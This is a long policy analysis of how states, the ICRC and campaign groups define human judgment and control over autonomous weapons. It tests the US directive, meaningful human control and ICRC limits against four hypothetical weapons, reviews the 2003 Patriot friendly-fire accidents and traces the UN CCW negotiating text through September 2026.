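A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, written after a 2018 conference, presents a scholarly version of the argument that questions the contrast between human and machine control. The post does not represent the ICRC's position. People write the software that determines when an autonomous weapon attacks and how it responds to its surroundings. Unless it malfunctions, the weapon carries out a process that people defined, although not necessarily the one a person would have followed on the spot. An army deciding whether to use it is choosing between a decision made live by a person and a process people specified earlier. The post concludes that autonomous control is itself an exercise of human control, whether or not anybody can intervene.

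A weapon's automated functions do not take decisions away from its operator. A missile's self-destruct timer, for example, takes no decision from the crew, because it carries out a choice that engineers made years before. The United States made a similar point in September when it said that automated controls have carried out human judgments for decades.

But if all human-written software counts as human control, the term is as empty as Article 36 feared. The post addresses this by setting a stricter test for *meaningful* control, which requires people to use whatever human or technical measures are necessary to ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law. Those measures may or may not include a person in or on the loop.

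The person who wrote the software also seldom plans the attack. The post acknowledges that operators who give a weapon a wide scope may be making only "broader, more policy-like decisions", while software applies them to individual targets. The more an operator's decision resembles a policy, the harder it is to see it as the judgment about a particular attack that the law expects. Pakistan drew a different conclusion from a similar premise. Its delegate said that only people set a weapon's area, time limit and target profile, so a text that mentions "control" without the word "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Egypt feared that, without that word, states might treat a weapon as compliant because of its technical controls alone.

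Machine learning makes the theory harder to apply. In the comments below the post, a reader asked how programmers could control what a machine learned after they had finished programming it. The reply was that developers would have to limit in advance what the machine could learn. The reply did not settle whether they must anticipate every change in behavior, or whether significant new behavior would need another legal review.

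### Judgments the law assigns to people

Israel's distinction between outcomes and decision-making is hard to maintain for proportionality, because the rule depends on what the attacker expected. If a commander expects to kill forty civilians in order to destroy one lorry, the attack is unlawful even if the missile lands in an empty field. Another attack may be lawful despite killing ten civilians, if nobody could reasonably have known they were there. An investigator could not tell from the results alone which attack was lawful.

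The United Kingdom's delegate pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on precautions. The article requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated advantage. Ukraine's delegate cited the reasonable military commander standard, which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. Sri Lanka's delegate shared Human Rights Watch's doubt that machines can make such judgments, but people would have the legal duty to make them even if machines could.

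This reply rests entirely on existing law, and several governments that reject a separate standard accept it. Czechia said that software may classify objects, but that people must make the legal assessment and the decision to use the weapon, and may not pass either to another autonomous system. Denmark said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but that complying with IHL when using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement. Australia denied that control and human judgment are a distinct legal obligation, but in United Nations talks on a later part of the draft, it also wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the judgment people have to make.

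So a means of compliance can still be compulsory. Egypt had made this point in March, when it proposed a sentence saying that human judgment and control are required to ensure compliance with IHL. The reply does not specify when someone has to make the judgment or how many strikes one judgment can cover.

### Constant care after launch

Norway argued that Article 57's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations means reassessing an attack as circumstances change. A judgment before activation may be enough, but not always. If a weapon is due to search a mountain pass for six hours, and after two hours a surveillance aircraft sees refugees entering the pass, the commander's original assessment was sound but is now out of date. Norway asked that whenever the law requires a judgment, people be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time, but it did not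 ask for constant direct control.

The Australian Army article contains much the same condition. It accepts that precautions taken during planning can satisfy the law, provided the planning assumptions stay valid for as long as the weapon is deployed. An army that stops watching after launch may not know when the assumptions no longer hold.

Norway's reply also rests on existing law, but the duty it relies on has limits. Under Article 57, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, or that too many civilians would be harmed for the military advantage expected. A commander who cannot observe the area is unlikely to learn either of these things, and nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it. The United States was therefore willing to list measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement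 only "to the extent feasible", and noted that IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. The United States, Israel and India have also not joined the protocol, though the ICRC regards the duty of constant care as customary law that binds every state.

The existing duty therefore requires a commander who learns of the refugees to stop the weapon if possible. It is less clear that the duty requires engineers to build weapons that can be stopped. The comparison with a shell is reasonable for a weapon that is active for a minute, but much less reasonable for one that searches for six hours, because an army could often watch the area and send a command during that time.

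### The difference between care and capacity

Pakistan's reply goes further. The chair's draft would have let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the weapon's use would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate warned that this determination could become a substitute for control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whatever ability it had to constrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, and someone can take great care without having that ability.

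Switzerland agreed that a prior assessment was not enough and wanted armies to take the technical and operational measures needed to put that assessment into practice. Austria could not accept a single advance authorization as sufficient. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that a determination made before activation becomes "progressively less meaningful" the longer the weapon operates by itself, and that existing practice already meets the proposed standard. Germany preferred Ireland's sentence to the chair's but would have cut "throughout the operation of the system", which could imply constant oversight.

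Whether this would require new law depends on what counts as capacity. The law already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and the ICRC bases its idea of control over effects on that rule. If a boundary, a time limit and a list of permitted targets are enough to give effect to a commander's judgment, Pakistan and Ireland are mostly spelling out existing duties. If they mean that someone must be able to intervene after launch, they are asking for a new rule, because armies lawfully use many weapons that nobody can call back. Pakistan thought the two sides might be closer than they seemed, since the United States also wanted people to give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control.

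Moral objections depend more clearly on new law. The post that treats software as human control accepts that states might have other reasons to require a person's involvement, such as the dignity of the people attacked, the public conscience, or the fear that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are not at risk. If these reasons are persuasive, it suggests recognizing a minimum level of human involvement as a requirement separate from whether a weapon is under control. Russia's working paper rejects ethical considerations as a sufficient basis for any restriction and calls bringing them into the talks counterproductive. India was willing to keep a reference to them in the Geneva text.

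## What each standard would permit in four cases

The choice of wording matters most if it changes which weapons a military may use. Four weapons are a reasonable test of this: a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, a munition that waits in the air for enemy radars, a drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its radio link, and a weapon that fires at people who match a sensor profile.

In this section, the American test is the 2023 directive, and meaningful human control means Article 36's four elements, applied to individual attacks. The ICRC's limits include the stricter version in its December 2025 paper. None of these standards replaces the law of war, so a commander can still break that law with a permitted weapon.

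### A ship's gun in automatic mode

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun or a small missile launcher as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of air defense systems, puts the reach of such weapons at around 15 kilometers. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly 45 seconds. Several of these weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds in automatic mode to detect and engage a target. The much larger Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

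The directive exempts the gun from senior review if operators supervise it and it fires only at materiel, to defend a crewed ship from fast or massed attacks. The gun must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but it would probably meet that requirement if the captain decides when to switch on automatic mode and an operator can switch it off.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots came to the same conclusion in a 2020 paper cited by Bode and Watts, which said that the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense seemed to fall within meaningful human control. These systems target munitions, operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, and allow a person to override them.

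The ICRC's limits also allow the gun on the open sea, where the crew can foresee what it will hit, but they are harder to apply on land. Read literally, the December 2025 paper's rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians or civilian objects are present would forbid Iron Dome's automatic mode in the towns it exists to protect. It would also forbid a tank's defense against rockets in such places. The ICRC could avoid this result by making an exception for weapons that only intercept munitions.

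Singapore used air defense to argue against a proposed duty to retain control throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, its delegate described a hypothetical system facing threats that arrive within seconds, and doubted that a person could think fast enough to intervene meaningfully. Singapore considered the duty impossible to put into practice and contradictory to the notion of autonomy.

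The reported response times support Singapore's objection. Nobody can confidently assess a target, decide that it is friendly and stop the gun in six seconds. The objection defeats any rule that a person must be able to veto every shot, but none of the three standards contains such a rule. They all let the crew exercise most of its judgment when it decides to switch on automatic mode, so a captain who leaves the gun in that mode all day near a busy airport has a much weaker claim to have controlled it.

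The result also depends on the target. The Russian arms exporter Rosoboronexport advertises an upgraded naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against missiles and "open enemy manpower" on shore. If such a gun selected people on shore as targets by itself, it would lose the American exemption and fall under the ICRC's proposed ban, even if its speed and supervision were the same as when it fired at missiles.

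### A munition that waits for radars

A loitering munition stays over an area for a long time, waiting for targets to appear. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars (Sauer 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). Suppose a commander sends such a weapon to search a 20-by-20-kilometer square for two hours, and nobody can contact it after launch.

The commander has chosen a type of target, not a particular radar or group of radars, so the Department of Defense would class the munition as autonomous. No exemption covers it, so senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. They can approve it if the weapon stays within the intended time and area and meets the other requirements. The directive does not specify whether two hours or 400 square kilometers is too much.

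Article 36 suggested in 2017 that reviewers ask what else might match the target profile, such as an airport's radar if the profile is carelessly written, and whether the area and period are small enough for a commander to evaluate particular strikes. It also wanted them to ask whether the weapon can report enough for someone to judge if it should continue, and whether the commander can deactivate it or change its settings. This munition does badly on these last questions because it reports nothing and nobody can deactivate it. But Article 36 acknowledges that its framework does not draw a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. A commander who has recent pictures of a desert that is empty except for two radar sites might have enough control, while one who searches a populated province almost certainly does not. Amoroso and Tamburrini would be stricter, because their scale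 has no exception for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision.

A military radar is a military objective by nature, so it is a type of target the ICRC would allow. But an area of 400 square kilometers usually contains a farm, a road or a village, and any of these would rule out the attack under the December 2025 paper. Even in an empty desert, the ICRC would require limits on time and area, and a mechanism to destroy or neutralize a weapon that nobody can deactivate. It has not set a maximum for either limit, so it is unclear whether two hours would be acceptable.

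A single munition of this kind strikes only once, but a commander could release twenty. Norway and Nigeria wanted the Geneva text to mention limits on how many engagements a weapon may carry out. Norway argued that requiring new authorization after a certain number keeps the results in line with the commander's original judgment. A cap on each weapon would do little here, because the commander could get around it by launching more munitions.

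### A drone that loses its radio link

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that connect small drones to their operators, so some drones can finish an attack without that link. The operator marks a vehicle in the drone's video, and software follows the vehicle's image if the link fails. If the link fails 500 meters from the target, a drone flying at 25 meters per second spends the last 20 seconds outside the operator's control.

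The Department of Defense would call this drone semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the vehicle and the software only guides the drone to it. The ICRC does not count a missile as autonomous when it follows a target that its operator has already chosen, so by the same reasoning its limits on autonomous weapons would not apply to this drone. The operator also seems to have meaningful control over the attack, because they judged a particular vehicle in a particular place less than half a minute before impact.

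Finland observed that all weapons have a point of no return, which is a good reason to think that losing the link does not by itself make an attack uncontrolled. Finland also noted that software may still abort an attack after that point, depending on its design. China told the Geneva group that some small systems deactivate automatically when disconnected, so jamming can either end an attack or leave a drone to finish it.

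Some points of no return are still less acceptable than others, even given Finland's argument. The drone reaches that point 20 seconds before impact, while the radar-hunting munition without a radio link reaches it at launch, perhaps two hours before it strikes. Much more can change in two hours, and the commander never chose the particular radar.

Suppose instead that the vehicle disappears behind trees and the software locks on to a similar one that comes out. If this is a malfunction, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because the directive classifies a weapon by what it is *intended* to engage. If engineers designed the drone to find a replacement, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval. An outsider may not be able to tell whether the switch was a malfunction or part of the design. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the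 Centre for International Governance Innovation, notes that armies usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that the weapons appear able to apply force without it.

The operator might also mark a soldier who then drops his rifle and raises his hands ten seconds before impact. Nobody can call off the attack, and none of the three standards would clearly have forbidden it, because a person chose the target. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not seem to protect the soldier either.

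### A weapon that fires at people

Suppose an armed drone searches one square kilometer of a half-abandoned village for thirty minutes and attacks any person-shaped heat source that appears to carry a rifle. No operator chooses the individual targets.

The directive does not prohibit this drone, but the drone would have to pass both senior reviews. The officials would have to decide whether a commander can exercise appropriate judgment over it, and they would not have to reject it just because it targets people.

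The words "meaningful human control" do not mention people as targets either, but the drone would very probably fail Article 36's test in the village, because the commander cannot know whether the next person who matches the profile will be a soldier, a farmer with a hunting gun or someone bringing a weapon to surrender it. A supervised gun covering a fenced strip that no civilian can enter is a harder case. It could arguably pass, because the commander knows a good deal about who might be there. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both want a separate ban on targeting people, which suggests they do not rely on the general phrase to exclude every such weapon.

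The ICRC would prohibit both the drone and the gun, however small the area or careful the commander.

| Weapon and setting | US directive | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | ICRC limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles, open sea, about six seconds to respond | Permitted without senior review, as a supervised defense against materiel | Permitted, because its limits are tight and a person can override it | Permitted, because the crew can foresee its effects and no civilians are present |
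| Radar-hunting munition, 400 square kilometers, two hours, no radio link | No determinate answer: two reviews, but no maximum time or area | No determinate answer: Article 36 draws no line, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would refuse | Forbidden if civilians are present; no determinate answer in an empty desert |
| Jammed drone, last 20 seconds, target chosen by the operator | Permitted without senior review, as semi-autonomous | Permitted, because the operator judged this target moments earlier | Outside the limits, because a person chose the target |
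| Jammed drone designed to find a replacement target | No determinate answer: two reviews | No determinate answer: depends on how far it can search and what else is nearby | Forbidden if civilians are present or the replacement is a person; otherwise no determinate answer |
| Weapon that selects people by sensor profile | No determinate answer: two reviews, but no ban | Very probably forbidden in a village; no determinate answer in a fenced strip | Forbidden everywhere |

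The American standard leaves the outcome open for any weapon that must go through senior review. By design, the directive leaves these decisions to officials who can look at the details. Meaningful human control leaves some cases open because states have not agreed on how much control is enough.

Where the two phrases do give an answer, it is usually the same one. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argues that proposed elements of meaningful human control, such as information about the target and the weapon's effects, repeat what the law of war already requires. If so, both phrases build on the same legal duties, which would explain why they agree about the ship's gun and the jammed drone. It would not show how large an area one judgment can cover.

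### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The ship's gun passes every test partly because a crew supervises it. Patriot, an American air defense system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shows that such supervision can achieve very little.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the crew saw a symbol on its screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks radars, coming directly towards it. The system sent the electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, received no reply, and the crew fired. In a near miss on 25 March, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery. On 2 April,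 Patriots shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot. Bode and Watts note that the two mistaken shootdowns made up 18 percent of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign.

The Tornado's crew had done nothing wrong. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew depended on a radio relay through a neighboring unit and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

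The software was also at fault. Its criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado matched them when it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the much narrower threat from Iraq.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on false alarms. An American investigation concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

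Other American reviews criticized how the army had organized the work. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticized the identification systems and the army's inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors.

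Bode and Watts write that the army used Patriot in automatic mode in this war, which left operators with little more than a veto. According to the British summary, the crew decided to launch. On either account, people had time to stop the attack but did not know enough to do so. Requiring an operator to approve each launch would probably not have saved the Tornado. Accurate information and a narrower target profile might have, and both are among Article 36's concerns. The directive's rules on training and realistic testing address the same weaknesses, but a supervised Patriot battery that protects an occupied base from missiles would qualify for the directive's exemption, so senior officials would not have to check that it met those rules.

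Singapore's problem arose in practice when the army tried giving people more authority over Patriot. Bode and Watts report that after the accidents, crews needed specific authorization from the air force before they could fire. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist, wrote that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

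In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley was skeptical of legal requirements for human decisions. He drew on more than 35 years of work on people and machines in air defense, and had led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents. Since 1987, American law has prohibited ballistic missile defenses from using lethal force except by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined an affirmative human decision in the decades since, and Hawley thought the law had barely affected how the army builds and operates such systems. In practice, he wrote, the requirement might mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. One law does not prove that all such wording fails, but this one uses much the same language as the current debate.

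### Bode and Watts on air defense

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, argue that the problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each, they described the automated functions and how these had changed. Where they could find the data, they also recorded how fast the system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room is left for human control.

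They then examined accidents involving four systems. Besides the Patriot cases, they studied three airliners that were shot down: an Iranian one by an American cruiser in 1988, killing 290 people; a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014; and a Ukrainian one by Iran near Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have little to do while the system works, but must notice when it is wrong and correct it within seconds. To exercise meaningful control, they would need to understand how the system chooses targets and the situation around it, and be able to question its output. Bode and Watts conclude that operators often cannot do these things, and that human control of some attacks has become meaningless. They also worry that armies now regard this as normal, so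 that a treaty based on current practice might approve it.

This is a serious challenge to the campaign's lenient treatment of Phalanx and Iron Dome, especially because Bode and Watts support a treaty themselves. But their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they describe its entries as indicative. A brochure that lists an automatic mode does not show how often a navy uses it. They also chose accidents as their cases, so the study cannot show how often supervision fails or whether crews without automation would make fewer mistakes.

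More automation might even have prevented two of the accidents. In 1988, the cruiser's system correctly displayed the airliner's change of altitude, and the crew disregarded it. In 2020, the Iranian operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach his commanders. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, since its software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that ships' self-defense systems sometimes work better with nobody in the loop.

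The study is therefore better evidence against treating an operator's presence as a safeguard than against automatic air defense in general. A captain who turns on a gun far from any air route does not need an operator to recognize an airliner in six seconds. Near an airport, the captain's case for automatic mode depends largely on the operator being able to do so, and the accidents are a good reason not to rely on that.

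### Control that begins before takeoff

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting and spoke with more than 50 practitioners for her research, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before takeoff, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the recommended weapon, an aim point, the weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within range, where a computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound,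 and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze whether the attack is lawful.

This pilot looks rather like Article 36's button-presser, yet few people would call the bombing uncontrolled. Ekelhof concludes that militaries distribute control among many people, often long before anyone releases a weapon. Staff may approve a target before they decide how to attack it. She would therefore ask how a military organization controls its important targeting decisions, not whether the last person in the sequence controls the weapon. Ekelhof developed this argument into a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

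Her account supports the American view that people can exercise judgment during planning. It also fits meaningful human control if the phrase applies to the organization as well as the operator. Article 36 already includes commanders, manufacturers and intelligence staff in its fourth element.

The Tornado accident shows how distributed control can fail. One group wrote criteria that were too broad, another planned flight routes without accounting for the Patriots' positions, and a third did not deliver the communications equipment. The Patriot crew trusted a system that depended on all three groups. Distributed control is safe only if someone checks that the groups' work fits together.

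In Ekelhof's example, people examined the F-16's target, a particular compound, before the flight. With an autonomous weapon such as the radar-hunting munition, analysts can study the area and engineers can test the profile, but nobody has examined the radar that the weapon will eventually strike. Planners can make up for this only if they know enough about everything in the area that might match the profile.

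### Where the standards differ

Under either phrase, a government could accept the ship's gun at sea and the jammed drone that follows a target its operator chose. The ICRC would not object to these weapons.

The standards differ on the weapon that targets people, but mainly because the ICRC has a specific rule against such weapons. A treaty that required "meaningful control" instead of "appropriate judgment" would probably prohibit the drone in the village but might still allow the gun in the fenced strip. States that want to prohibit both would need to write that into the treaty.

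For the radar-hunting munition, the most important difference between the standards is who decides how it may be used. Pentagon officials can approve a two-hour search in private, and another government could approve a ten-hour one under the same wording. Meaningful human control would also allow this unless states agreed on how to limit area and time. The ICRC's rule about civilians would settle most such cases without a numerical limit, but it would also rule out some attacks that the law of war now permits.

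## How the UN text on the human role changed, 2014 to September 2026

Governments could settle the case of the radar-hunting munition by agreeing how far and how long a weapon may search. The texts they have negotiated in Geneva mention limits on area and duration, but none gives a number. Their description of the human role has also changed several times. Many diplomats first used "meaningful human control", and the group turned to "human-machine interaction" in 2019. Later drafts combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaign's term, "control", in the phrase "human judgement and control". In September 2026, in the last week of a three-year mandate, negotiators reversed the order of the two nouns and removed much of the detail that had explained them.

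### Early phrases, 2014 to 2023

In 2013, the CCW's members asked for an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The meeting's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" and did not mention human control. But Belgium's delegate recalled in 2026 that many delegations, including Belgium's, had started out in favor of meaningful human control.

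Roff and Moyes began their 2016 briefing for delegates with the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Almost any government can accept that premise, but governments found it harder to agree on how much control is enough. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, found that supporters and opponents of the weapons agreed on the need for some human control but still had no common definition of it.

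The eleven guiding principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019 do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". One principle instead calls for "human-machine interaction", a term the United States had used in the title of its 2018 working paper. The interaction should ensure that states use autonomous weapons lawfully, and it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. This is a weaker requirement than control, because a programmer who writes a warning message and an operator who reads it both interact with the weapon, even if neither can affect an attack.

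"Control" remained elsewhere in the 2019 report, where it referred to the military hierarchy. The American delegate reminded the group in 2026 that it had agreed to apply the main rules on attacks "through a chain of responsible command and control by human beings". In the same report, the group had also accepted that the law could require people to be able to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

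Three years later the talks were stuck on terminology, according to *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a paper published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Governments could not agree whether the campaign's phrase added anything. The group's 2023 report avoided this dispute by describing conduct instead. States agreed not to use weapons that were incapable of complying with IHL. When necessary, they should also limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Each government could decide when that was necessary, but the group now had a list of measures to build on.

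### The December 2025 text and its five measures

At the end of 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a rolling text in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a separate background paper from the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates were still debating what that phrase meant in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025)).

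Pakistan answered at that session that judgment covers the legal questions of distinction, proportionality and precautions, while control is the ability to act on those judgments by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. At the end of the week, Brazil read out a statement by 42 countries that wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

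The 18 December *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) gives the fullest version of the compromise. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" is close to the American term "appropriate" and takes the place of "meaningful". The singular verb "is" also makes judgment and control one requirement, which is how Israel feared people would read them.

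Five measures then describe what states should do:

1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations".
2. Make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
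4. Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
5. Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

If a commander sent a drone to look for rocket launchers in a valley, these measures would require the commander to consider who lives there, set a boundary and a time limit, and decide how many launchers the drone could attack before someone authorized more strikes. The drone could not add the lorries supplying the launchers to its targets by itself. If the radio link failed, a self-destruct timer would satisfy the fourth measure, because "and/or" allows an automatic mechanism to replace a human command.

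This wording was still less demanding than it looks, because it only said that states "should" take the measures and it left the list open-ended. A government could argue that other measures served just as well, but one that ignored all five would have had trouble explaining how it was exercising control.

The December text also prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It directs states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. These provisions would rule out some weapons before anyone had to decide how humans should control them.

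### The July 2026 draft report

In January 2026 the chair presented further changes to observers, including campaign groups (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, Acheson, 2026). At the March session he was considering whether to put the elements in the conclusions of the group's report or attach them as an annex, as the group had done with the 2019 principles, according to the United Nations transcript. He chose the conclusions and circulated a first draft of the report on 7 July.

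By then the central phrase was simply "human judgement and control". A separate paragraph dealt with context, and a new sentence clarified that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. The list of measures had shrunk from five to four. The restriction to "military objects" had been removed, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC treats that restriction as a limit to objects that are military objectives by nature.

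The July draft was also stronger than the December one in that it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for traceability and explainability. None of these four terms appears in the December text, so diplomats were removing a fairly recent addition when they deleted them in September. However, the December measure on anticipating and controlling a weapon's effects had already covered part of what these terms required.

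The ICRC wanted states to keep this requirement, along with the four measures and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It warned states not to lose the "current level of detail" in the measures. Human Rights Watch took the same position in its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it was or make it stronger.

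### Why the order of the words mattered

By the time Docherty spoke, the chair had already proposed a new version of the central paragraph, which referred to "control and human judgment". Most readers would apply "human" to both nouns in the old phrase, but in the new one it applies only to judgment, so control could come from a person, a procedure or a piece of software. The chair could have reversed the nouns without this effect by writing "human control and judgment". Docherty asked him to link "human" to both.

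A second sentence in the revision began with the statement that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly". This restored much of what the reversal had removed. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, Greece preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one because the text was clear that people exercise the control. Bulgaria would accept the new phrase only if the second sentence stayed.

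The United Kingdom gave the most developed argument for the change. Its delegate said that control includes how a state governs its armed forces and their equipment, and that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of this. For example, an automatic boundary can control a drone without human intervention by shutting it down when it leaves its assigned area. The UK wanted the text to recognize such controls, while reserving for people the legal judgments that the controls put into effect. It also thought that focusing on one person's responsibility at a single moment could hide the work of designers, testers and planners.

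That is a reasonable description of how armies operate, but it does not require dropping "human". A person still has to set the boundary, and "human control" could cover an automatic mechanism that people set up for a known purpose. Israel's reason for supporting the reversal was more clearly tied to the wording, since it had objected to joining the nouns in a way that suggested continuous supervision. Australia also supported the change.

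Norway called the old phrase "already a major concession". It wanted to keep "human" in front of "control" because people should retain the central role in using force, still have to interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and must be able to apply the result to the weapon. Norway thought these points needed emphasis because technology was making it possible to delegate more and more of the work to machines. It would have preferred to agree on what the phrase did and did not mean, but was willing to accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

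Pakistan's delegate also agreed with a statement by the African group that judgment precedes and informs control. On this view, a commander first works out what the law requires, then makes the weapon comply. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that if control became a purely technical matter, courts would struggle to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure, because criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended.

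Japan accepted the African group's account of judgment coming before control, yet supported putting control first in the text. This suggests that the sequence was not the real source of disagreement.

China wanted human control to be the core of the paragraph because it regarded judgment as part of people's control over weapons. It supported returning to the original phrase to help the group reach a compromise. But it also proposed cutting the references to scale, duration and area from the measures, leaving only the types of targets, because it found the other limits too restrictive.

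That morning, the United States had made a proposal on the central paragraph. By Pakistan's account, the proposal counted measures taken before the weapon was used as a way of giving effect to human judgment. This would allow all human control to be exercised before launch, which Ireland and others were trying to prevent. In the afternoon, the United States suggested the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", so it evidently accepted using "human" and "control" together to describe a military hierarchy.

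Ireland disliked the reversed word order but would accept it in exchange for a more important concession, its own sentence about acting on judgments throughout the weapon's operation, including after launch. Belgium would support this trade only if the measures also remained mandatory. Israel, Finland and Singapore had concerns about the Irish wording.

That Tuesday, the chair said the group was "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. The reversed phrase stayed in the text, and by Friday Turkey's delegate was describing references to "control and human judgment" throughout.

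### The fight over the measures

Changing the sentence that introduced the measures could have weakened all of them. Israel wanted it to say that measures "can include, where appropriate, the following". Australia could not support wording that required the measures in every circumstance. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory, but would accept text that made them neither mandatory nor optional. The chair's version left open whether they were mandatory, and Norway praised it for this as "quite clever".

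Delegates also disagreed about the individual measures. The chair's revision omitted the limit on the number of engagements, leaving the broader term "scale of operation" to cover it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC joined Norway and Nigeria in asking to restore the limit, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Under a limit on "scale", a commander would know exactly when to reconsider only if someone translated it into a number, such as two strikes.

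The measure on mission parameters would have stopped a weapon from substantially changing its task unless a person made or authorized the change. Belgium wanted that person to be someone operating the system. Otherwise, its delegate said, a manufacturer's employee with no part in the operation might approve a change the weapon proposed. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. Under the Israeli wording, the drone in the valley could add supply lorries to its list of targets without human approval, as long as attacking them was lawful.

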